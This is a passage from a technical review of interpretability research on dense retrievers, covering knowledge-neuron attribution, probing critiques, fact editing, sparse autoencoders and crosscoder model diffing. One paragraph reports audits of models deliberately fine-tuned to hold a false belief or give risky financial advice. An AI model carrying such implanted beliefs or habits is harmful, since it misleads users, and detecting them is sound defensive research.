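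*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories. But a neuron that responds to a recognisable pattern doesn't necessarily store a fact.

### Scoring a neuron's contribution

To find the neurons behind a particular fact, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". They scaled one neuron's activation at the mask from zero to its actual value $\bar a_i$ and added up the gradient of the correct word's probability $P$ along the way:

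$$\mathrm{Attr}(a_i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients applied to a neuron instead of an input word. Because only one number changes, the integral equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron on and 0.45 with it off, the score is 0.15.

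Dai and colleagues kept neurons whose scores were at least a fifth of the highest and that appeared for most rewordings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the correct word's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

Reichman and Heck adapted the method for DPR, but they describe scaling a neuron's weights instead of its activation. At any one position, scaling the value vector has the same effect as scaling the activation, since both give $\alpha a_i v_i$. Scaling the key vector has a different effect, because the key is applied before the nonlinear function $\sigma$. Changing the weights also affects every position in the text, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the activation only at the mask.

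An embedding model also has no masked word whose probability could serve as the output. Yao and colleagues say that Reichman and Heck did not make clear in the original paper what they measured instead. In their own version, Yao and colleagues measured each neuron's effect on the text vector.

### Can a probe pick the right passage?

Reichman and Heck first tested whether DPR's vectors distinguish relevant passages better than BERT's. They trained linear probes on questions from Natural Questions. Each probe received the vectors of a question, a passage that answers it, and one to four hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but do not answer the question. The probe had to pick the passage that does.

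| Passages | Chance | BERT, last layer | DPR, last layer | BERT, best layer | DPR, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Reichman and Heck conclude that BERT could already tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones and that DPR training did not improve this. DPR did slightly worse than BERT, mostly in its last two layers, but with five passages it scored higher at layer 8 (0.58 to BERT's 0.54).

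As with any probe, success would not show that the encoder uses the information. But these probes have a more basic problem, which is easiest to see in the version that Yao and colleagues built. Their probe joins the question vector $q$ and the passage vectors $p_1, \dots, p_N$ end to end and gives each passage slot $j$ the score

$$u_j = w_j \cdot q + \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_{jk} \cdot p_k + b_j$$

The question contributes $w_j \cdot q$ to slot $j$ whichever passage is there, so it can bias the probe towards the first or second slot but cannot make it favour the passage that answers the question.

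Suppose one passage is about Dublin and the other about Oslo, and the questions ask for the capitals of Ireland and Norway. Two questions and two passage orders make four cases, and no choice of weights gets all four right. If the order is random, any accuracy above chance has to come from the passages alone. For example, the opening paragraphs of articles might answer questions more often than other passages do.

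Reichman and Heck describe a linear probe with the same inputs, so the problem probably affects their results too. Their scores may show only that BERT and DPR vectors encode the type of passage about equally well. A probe with the score $q^\top M p_j$, where $M$ is a learned matrix, would be a fairer test because it would let the question interact with each passage.

Retrieval itself did change a great deal. Reichman and Heck searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for "when were manatees put on the endangered list". Base BERT's top five results came from articles including "Ivory trade", "Namib Desert Horse" and "Bile bear", while DPR's came from "Manatee conservation" and "Endangered Species Act of 1973". BERT's vectors may have contained the relevant information in a form that simple comparison could not use, as with its averaged vectors on similarity tasks, but these probes cannot show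 whether they did.

Yao and colleagues also found that DPR training gave no advantage on this test, with either Natural Questions or MS MARCO, although their accuracies were 10 to 15% lower. In their tests, DPR's passage encoder often did worse than both BERT and the question encoder, whereas Reichman and Heck had reported identical scores for the two encoders at every layer, which would be surprising for two networks trained separately.

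### More active neurons

Reichman and Heck next counted the neurons that scored at least a tenth of the maximum in both the intermediate ($W_1$) and output ($W_2$) sublayers of each feed-forward layer. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they kept neurons that responded to only some wordings, because they were interested in the overall pattern.

DPR's question encoder had more neurons above the threshold in the intermediate sublayers than BERT did. In the output sublayers, the two models had similar numbers, except in the early layers, where DPR had fewer. For eight example questions, BERT had between 38 and 220 neurons above the threshold, and DPR had between 287 and 1,522.

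They interpret the intermediate sublayer as keys and the output sublayer as values. On this reading, DPR training adds keys to the same stored knowledge, so differently worded texts can reach it. They call this "decentralisation", a shift from a few precise keys for a fact in BERT to many less precise ones in DPR.

The key-value view does not support this reading, because each key has exactly one value. A layer that uses 100 more keys also uses 100 more values. The 768 outputs of the second sublayer are the coordinates of the blended vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, not values. Several keys could still lead to the same content if their values pointed in similar directions, but showing this would require comparing the value vectors, not just counting neurons.

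The count also depends on the highest score. Suppose four neurons score 100, 9, 8 and 7 in BERT, and the threshold is a tenth of the highest score. The threshold is then 10, so one neuron counts as active. If fine-tuning only lowers the top score to 50, the threshold drops to 5 and all four count, although three have not changed. Reichman and Heck found the same trend with thresholds from 0.005 to 0.3 times the highest score, but all of these thresholds also depend on that score. The raw scores, along with the top ten neurons' share of the total score, would show whether other neurons gained influence or the top one lost it.

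The top score could plausibly drop after fine-tuning. In base MPNet, one dimension dominated the similarities between token vectors, and after fine-tuning none did. If BERT has a similar dimension, the neurons that write to it could have very high scores before fine-tuning and much lower ones afterwards. The number of "active" neurons would then rise because the geometry changed, without any change in how the network stores facts.

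Even a real increase need not involve knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. Switching off such neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use, which they distinguish from knowledge.

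The neurons that the method finds can also depend on how a question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared the neurons found for different wordings of the same fact in three decoders. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had largely different neurons for different wordings according to all three attribution methods used. This is a problem for the decentralisation claim that different wordings reach the same knowledge. Testing that claim would require measuring how far the neurons for several wordings of each question overlap, before and after fine-tuning.

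### Other datasets, encoders and retrievers

Yao and colleagues repeated the neuron count on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and report that DPR training increased activation in the intermediate sublayers by 32% to 41%. This supports the original finding for the question encoder. The size of the increase can't be compared directly with the 4- to 36-fold rise in counts in the eight examples, because Yao and colleagues measured the percentage of texts for which each neuron passed the threshold.

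The passage encoder also had more active neurons in its intermediate sublayers. But its output sublayers were about equally active in the early and middle layers and more active in the later ones, without the early drop seen in the question encoder. Reichman and Heck had reported much the same pattern for both encoders.

Two other retrievers showed the opposite effect. Contriever, which is built from BERT and uses mean pooling, had fewer active neurons than BERT in every intermediate sublayer. RepLlama, which is built from the decoder Llama 2 and uses the last token's vector, also had fewer than its base model. Unlike DPR, RepLlama did much better than its base model on the probing test, with accuracy 18 to 22% higher in the deeper layers.

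Yao and colleagues suggest that mean pooling explains the Contriever result, because it spreads the representation over all tokens and so reduces the need for specialised neurons. Their comparison cannot isolate pooling, though, because Contriever and DPR differ in many other ways:

| | DPR | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Text vector | CLS | Mean of all tokens |
| Encoders | Separate for questions and passages | One for both |
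| Training pairs | Questions with passages that answer them | Two random crops of one document |
| Negatives | Other passages in the batch and hard negatives from BM25 | Texts from earlier batches |

The Contriever details come from *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* by Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), who also deleted 10% of the tokens from each crop. Any of these differences could affect the neuron count.

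The choice of pooling also changes the baseline. Yao and colleagues compared DPR with BERT's CLS vector and Contriever with BERT's averaged vector. The two baselines have identical weights, but a neuron can affect the average strongly and the CLS vector hardly at all. Part of the reversal could therefore come from a difference in how many neurons count as active in BERT before fine-tuning. One could separate the effects by fine-tuning BERT twice on the same pairs, once with each pooling rule, and measuring every model with both rules.

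Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neuron attribution may not be reliable for studying dense retrieval. Their reproduction makes it unlikely that the DPR result was an artifact of one dataset, but it uses the same relative threshold and is open to the same doubts about what the neurons represent.

### Removing facts before fine-tuning

The third experiment tests most directly whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. Reichman and Heck selected 284 questions that both DPR and the probes on BERT had matched to the right passage. They used GPT-4 to write a false statement for each question, then edited BERT to overwrite the true fact. They used three editing methods. Transformer-Patcher adds a small component to the last layer for each fact. MALMEN and MEND use a second network to calculate changes to BERT's weights, here only in the last three layers.

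A fact counted as removed if the probe could no longer pick the right passage. Reichman and Heck then trained the edited BERT with DPR and checked whether the removed facts had returned. Between 81% and 100% were still absent, depending on the editing method. They conclude that DPR can retrieve only knowledge already in its base model.

The percentages apply only to facts that the edits successfully removed, and Reichman and Heck do not say how many of the 284 that was. They also report no controls. Editing may have damaged BERT's vectors more generally, in which case DPR training would produce a worse retriever for many questions, including those about unedited facts. Testing unedited facts in the edited model would show whether it did. The removal test also relies on the probe, and if the probe cannot match questions to passages, its failure after an edit does not show that BERT has lost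 a fact.

Facts may also fail to return after other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in decoders and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks. Many edits disappeared. In one setting, the success rate for 1,000 edits in Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. But the original answer did not always come back. In one example, an edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", and the model answered "London" after fine-tuning. Contrastive learning may therefore have little to do with why a gap persists after DPR training.

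These edits may also be a poor model of ordinary gaps in knowledge. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are concentrated in the layers they modify, while knowledge from pretraining is spread over several layers. An edit to BERT's last layers could therefore disrupt the use of a fact but leave much of the information in place.

### Does a retriever need to know the answer?

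A model can find a passage that states a fact without being able to recall the fact itself. For "Where was Arve Furset born?", the question encoder has to represent the name and the kind of information wanted, and the passage encoder has to keep the same name in its vector. Neither needs to have stored his birthplace, because the passage states it.

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested DPR on simple questions about entities. DPR found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for only 25.4% of birthplace questions, and it did worst on rarely mentioned people. They then fine-tuned it on up to 8,000 other birthplace facts that shared no tokens with the test facts. Its accuracy on the test questions rose to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%.

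The extra training must have taught DPR something general, such as keeping names distinct in the vectors of biographical passages, because it could not have taught DPR where the people in the test were born. Training the passage encoder alone gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for training the question encoder alone, so most of the problem was in how DPR represented passages. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can improve retrieval without adding the tested facts. It also shows that a retrieval failure is poor evidence of missing knowledge, since different training data can fix the failure.

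A lack of knowledge about people and places may still limit retrieval. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, gave a BERT-based retriever access to a separate, updatable table of vectors for such entities. Accuracy improved on three datasets, especially on the questions that Sciavolino and colleagues had collected. Developers can therefore improve retrieval by supplying knowledge that the base model lacks.

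Fine-tuning can also add facts to an encoder. The passage re-ranker that Wallat and colleagues tested lost some of BERT's facts but also gained new ones, which they put at 16.5%. This is evidence against a general rule that training for relevance adds no facts, but it does not show that DPR gains them, because the re-ranker is a cross-encoder. Up to layer 6, the re-ranker and the other fine-tuned models had nearly the same factual knowledge as BERT, so both the losses and the gains were mostly in the upper half of the network.

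The best-supported result is therefore only that, after DPR training, more intermediate neurons in the question encoder have a noticeable effect relative to the strongest neuron. This could result from reusing stored knowledge, learning new associations, or a change in geometry that involves neither.

Freezing the feed-forward weights during fine-tuning would give a clearer answer. If DPR retrieved just as well when only its attention weights could change, the feed-forward layers would not need to store anything new, although their activations would still change because their inputs would. If retrieval got worse only on questions about facts unique to the fine-tuning data, that would suggest the feed-forward layers normally learn those facts. If it got worse on all questions, that would suggest they have a more general role, such as giving more weight to names and other informative words.

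## What could a shared feature dictionary show?

A crosscoder describes the internal vectors of two models with one shared list of features. Trained on a base encoder and its fine-tuned version, it could show which features both models represent, which only the base model has, and which fine-tuning added. Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder for a BERT-type encoder and an embedding model made from it, so this use is a proposal. But researchers have compared chat models this way and trained simpler dictionaries on fine-tuned retrievers.

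### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are awkward units for comparing models because a layer's output usually combines many of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, as long as only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It turns a vector $h$ into a much longer code $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the code:

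$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j\,d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the decoder vector $d_j$ is what that feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\lVert d_j\rVert$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, makes the code sparse. Some newer versions replace it with a direct limit on the number of active features. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ strongest across a batch of $n$ vectors, so a complicated vector can use more features than a simple one. Researchers usually find out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

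### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models. Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder reads the base vector $h^B$ and the fine-tuned vector $h^F$ and computes one code $f$ from the two together. Separate decoders then rebuild each vector:

$$\hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^B + b^B, \qquad \hat h^F = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^F + b^F$$

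The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty that counts both decoders:

$$\lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2 + \lVert h^F-\hat h^F\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^F\rVert\big)$$

A feature that is useless for one model should end up with a decoder vector of length zero there. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^F\rVert-\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^F\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right)$$

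*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature base-only if $\Delta_j$ is below 0.1, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the fine-tuned model if above 0.9.

Here is an invented example with three features and two dimensions, for the token "guitar" in "a man is playing guitar":

| Feature | Strength | Base decoder | Fine-tuned decoder | $\Delta$ |
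|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.5 |
| A noun fits here | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Text about a performance | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

Without the bias terms, the base reconstruction is (4, 6) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 2). We would conclude that fine-tuning kept the instrument feature, dropped the grammatical one and added a feature about the whole text.

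Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

The relative norm ignores direction. If the fine-tuned decoder for "musical instrument" were (0, 4) instead of (4, 0), $\Delta$ would still be 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues found that nearly all shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not. The problem was much larger in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its weights for each token. Many features counted as shared had decoder vectors in the two models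 that were almost at right angles to each other.

If a feature had equal norms but different directions in the two encoders, that would suggest the fine-tuned model still holds the information, but in a format that the original MLM head may not be able to read.

### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues used the L1 penalty to train a crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small decoder, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were also present in the base model. These shared features seemed exclusive to the chat model because the penalty had produced two kinds of artefact.

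**Complete Shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in one model. Suppose a feature really contributes an amount $c$ to a model's vector, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $y$. For a feature that is always active at the same strength, the loss for that model is $(c-y)^2+\lambda y$, which is lowest at

$$y = \max\left(0,\; c-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

If $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 2 in the fine-tuned model shrinks to 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0. The relative norm is then 1, the same as if fine-tuning had created the feature, although fine-tuning only made the feature five times stronger.

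**Latent Decoupling** splits a concept into separate features for the two models. If every decoder vector has length 1 and every active feature has strength 1, the penalty for one shared feature is $\lambda(1+1)$. The penalty for a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature that always fire together is $\lambda\cdot 1+\lambda\cdot 1$, which is the same, so training with this penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one classified as base-only and the other as fine-tuned-only, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

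They detect both artefacts with a method called Latent Scaling, which takes a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's vectors:

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^F-h^B(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The same fit on the fine-tuned model gives $\beta_j^F$. The ratio $\beta_j^B/\beta_j^F$ is near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.2. To tell the artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors. The missing base contribution is in the error after Complete Shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after Latent Decoupling, because other features have supplied it.

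Their main remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. This removes the pressure to shrink decoder vectors, and splitting a concept now uses two active-feature slots instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the Latent Scaling test.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms in half by norm. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the higher-norm half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-norm half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling picked out the important features, but ranking by relative norm did not.

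Even with BatchTopK, using every feature closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the part of the vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

A simpler method may capture more of the difference. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to this work, trained an ordinary SAE on $h^F-h^B$, the difference between the two models' vectors. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. But such an SAE contains only what changed, so it cannot list the features that stayed the same, which are also needed to study reuse.

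### Reserving room for differences

Crosscoders also tend to favour shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the high firing rate with artificial data, but only when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features. In that case, exclusive features seem to combine several patterns, because a feature that helps only one model has to be useful more often to be worth including. To counter this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalised them less, so that these features would capture what the models have in common.

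Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, developed this idea for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes inside the model can be small and rare. They set aside 20% of the features as shared and added a loss on the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^F-h^B)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j\,(d_j^F-d_j^B)\Big\rVert^2$$

Only the non-shared features can reduce this loss. The training text included responses from both models, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

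Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms. They added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model was running and checked whether the trained behaviour appeared or faded. At least one of the three features had this effect in each of the ten models. The method with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four.

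In several cases, adding the direction to the base model also produced the new behaviour. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to that direction, which suggests that fine-tuning used this existing ability.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a slightly different relative norm, the fine-tuned decoder's length divided by the sum of both lengths, and every non-shared feature stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is fairly easy because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. A harder test for encoders would compare two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. Features exclusive to one run would show how much of an apparent change is incidental.

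*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one shared set. The design prevents the features reserved for A from contributing to B's reconstruction. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives.

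Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. A feature reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The design makes these features exclusive to one model even if both models represent the concept, so the researchers needed an independent check. They learned a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and used a language model to judge whether the direction had the same effect in both models. The reserved features usually transferred less well than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder.

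They warn that most reserved features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some interesting ones appeared in only two of three training runs. In early tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, they also found "mirror features". These seem to be related to the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, in which both models get similar numbers of exclusive features that fire in similar contexts. An encoder and its embedding version are also a base model and its fine-tuned version, so reserved features might produce many false differences between them.

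### Dictionaries trained on embedding models

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on the final text vectors of SimLM, a dense retriever. They used about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. They searched with reconstructed vectors instead of the originals to see how much information the features keep. To test whether each feature has a clear meaning, they gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate the feature and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out.

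| Active features | Search score | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76% |

The search score is the average, across queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten results. SimLM's original vectors score 0.411. Using more active features keeps more information but makes each feature harder to interpret. There is no agreed number of active features for retrievers, but *Xetrieval* (2026), which compared seven kinds of SAE with similar tests, favours 256.

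Park and colleagues also used a language model to describe the features and tested the descriptions on people. Given only the descriptions and strengths of a passage's features, people picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. In 90% to 94% of cases, they also correctly predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. The features therefore describe much of what the retriever represents. But Park and colleagues studied only the fine-tuned model, so these features could all have existed before fine-tuning.

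Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, come closer to a comparison. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the last-layer token vectors of three retrievers, allowing 16 active features per token. To represent a text, they add up each feature's strength over all the tokens and take the square root of the total. They then search with BM25, treating features as words.

This works well partly because a few features are very common and many are rare, as with words, so BM25 can give the rare ones more weight. About a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". A tenth cover a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing, and most of the rest cover a broad topic, such as archaeology.

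The table gives the average search quality (nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1) on 15 datasets. BM25 with ordinary words scores 0.419.

| Model | Its usual method | BM25 on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned | not reported | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever and Nomic normally use one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, which may be why the features do not improve on its usual method. Contriever gained much more on LIMIT, a test designed to be hard for single vectors, where the share of relevant documents ranked in the top 20 rose from 3% to 51%. Contriever's token vectors evidently contain a lot of information about individual words that its averaged vector does not make available.

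Clavié and colleagues conclude from BERT's low score that retrieval training supplies the necessary information. The comparison with Contriever is useful because Contriever is built from BERT, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. An SAE uses its 16 features to reduce reconstruction error as much as possible. If a few dominant dimensions account for much of the variation in BERT's vectors, as they do in base MPNet's, the SAE may use its features for those dimensions and leave out weaker information about words. Fine-tuning could then raise the score by changing the geometry, without adding any information. The gap also varied widely between datasets. BERT scored 0.711 and Contriever 0.860 on matching duplicate Quora questions, but they scored 0.083 and 0.366 on MS MARCO.

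The SAEs were also separate, so BERT's features cannot be matched with Contriever's. A crosscoder trained on both models would provide that match.

### Which vectors should the dictionary use?

An encoder and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokenizer, so their token vectors can be paired directly. With mean pooling, a dictionary of last-layer token vectors also describes the text vector, because averaging the tokens just averages the strengths:

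$$s^F = \frac1n\sum_t h_t^F \approx \sum_j \bar f_j\,d_j^F + b^F, \qquad \bar f_j = \frac1n\sum_t f_j(t)$$

With CLS pooling, the embedding uses only one vector per text. If a text has 100 tokens, the CLS position supplies 1% of the training examples, and the dictionary might represent it poorly unless training samples that position more often. Special tokens were important in chat models, where Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens that mark the structure of a conversation.

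Embedding models normally read text without masks, but a dictionary trained only on such text could miss some of what fine-tuning removed, because features that help BERT guess a hidden word may be active mainly at masked positions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains separate dictionaries on masked and unmasked positions in diffusion language models, which also learn to fill in masked tokens.

Most chat-model studies use a middle layer, but contrastive fine-tuning mostly changes the outputs of an encoder's last layers, so it would make sense to train crosscoders on several layers, including the last. This should be practical, since Clavié and colleagues trained each SAE in under two hours on one GPU.

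### Correcting for length and anisotropy

Fine-tuning makes an encoder's output vectors much shorter, which would distort a crosscoder. If the base vectors were ten times as long as the fine-tuned ones, a 10% error in a base vector would add 100 times as much to the loss as a 10% error in a fine-tuned one, so training would mostly fit the dictionary to the base model. A feature that fine-tuning left unchanged apart from the tenfold shrinkage would also have a relative norm of 0.05, so it would count as base-only. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this distortion in Gemma, where the chat model's longer vectors shifted all the relative norms upwards.

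The obvious remedy, dividing each model's vectors by their typical length (much as Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer separately), can create the opposite error for encoders. Suppose the base vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the fine-tuned vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Fine-tuning has removed a large shared component and left the informative second dimension unchanged. Dividing by length shrinks the base model's second coordinates to about 0.1 in size but leaves the fine-tuned ones at 1. A feature for the second dimension would then have a relative norm of about 0.95 and look new.

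Subtracting each model's average vector before scaling fixes this example, and the relative norm becomes 0.5. The change in the average is an effect of fine-tuning, so a study should report it separately. Subtracting the average may not be enough for a model like base MPNet, whose dominant dimension also varies between tokens. Repeating the analysis without that dimension would be a sensible check on which features still count as new.

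### When a feature spreads through the sentence

Fine-tuning also makes the tokens of a sentence more alike, which could easily look like new content in a crosscoder. Suppose that in "a man is playing guitar", the base model represents music at "playing" and "guitar", while the fine-tuned model represents it equally strongly at all seven tokens, including the two special tokens. The crosscoder uses one code per token for both models. If it has a single music feature that is active at every token, the best base decoder is 2/7 as long as the fine-tuned one. This gives a relative norm of 0.86, so the feature would almost count as new. If the crosscoder instead has a shared feature for "playing" and "guitar" and another feature for the other five tokens, the second feature would have a relative norm of 1, even though fine-tuning only changed where the information appears.

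BatchTopK would not solve this problem, because the base model actually lacks the feature at those five tokens. For each apparently new feature, a researcher could check whether a shared or base-only feature with the same meaning is active anywhere else in the same texts. A researcher could also train a second crosscoder on mean-pooled vectors, which do not depend on which token carries the information. This would require many more texts, since each one supplies only one training example.

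An alternative without a shared code is to train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and track how each feature changes. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

### Testing features on similarity scores

Even a correctly classified feature may have no effect on the embedding. The chat-model studies test features by their effect on predicted words or generated text, but for an embedding model the natural measure is the similarity between two texts. With mean pooling and a last-layer dictionary, one can remove feature $j$ from the text vector $s$ and compare the result with another text's vector $s'$:

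$$e_j = \mathrm{sim}(s,\,s')-\mathrm{sim}\big(s-\bar f_j\,d_j^F,\;s'\big)$$

A large $e_j$ means that the feature makes these two texts look more alike. To test whether the feature helps the model tell texts apart, one can remove it from all texts and see whether the correlation with human similarity ratings or the quality of search results drops. This is a better test than averaging $e_j$ over many pairs, because a feature that raised every similarity equally would have a large average effect without helping the model tell texts apart. Removing random directions of the same size would provide a control.

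Running the same test on the base model, using $d_j^B$, would help distinguish reused features from newly learned ones. If a feature is shared but affects the ratings only after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has probably increased the influence of information the base model already had. If the Latent Scaling test identifies a feature as new, and the feature is absent from the base model's representations of the same texts and affects the ratings, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning added it.

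A dictionary describes what the vectors contain, so neither result would identify which attention heads or feed-forward layers are responsible. A shared feature could come from different components in the two models. Finding those components requires swapping parts between the base and fine-tuned encoders.

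## How could patching between two checkpoints locate the changed circuits?

A base encoder and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, so any part of one can be swapped into the other. A researcher can put an attention head's old weights back into the fine-tuned model, or its new weights into the base model, and test how well the resulting model compares sentences. Like the crosscoder comparison, this experiment is still a proposal, but studies of other kinds of fine-tuning suggest what the results might be and how they could be misleading.

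### Scoring a hybrid

The test data would consist of triples: a text $x$, a paraphrase $x^+$ and a distractor $x^-$. For "a man is playing guitar", the paraphrase could be "someone is strumming a guitar" and the distractor "a man is playing chess". The distractor shares more words with the text than the paraphrase does, so counting shared words gives the wrong answer. The score is the margin between the two similarities, averaged over all triples:

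$$m = \mathrm{sim}(x, x^+) - \mathrm{sim}(x, x^-)$$

Write $m(C)$ for the margin of a hybrid that has fine-tuned weights in the components $C$ and base weights everywhere else. Then $m(\varnothing)$ is the base model's margin and $m(\text{all})$ the fine-tuned model's. Each component $c$ gets two measurements:

$$\text{loss}_c = m(\text{all}) - m(\text{all without } c), \qquad \text{gain}_c = m(\{c\}) - m(\varnothing)$$

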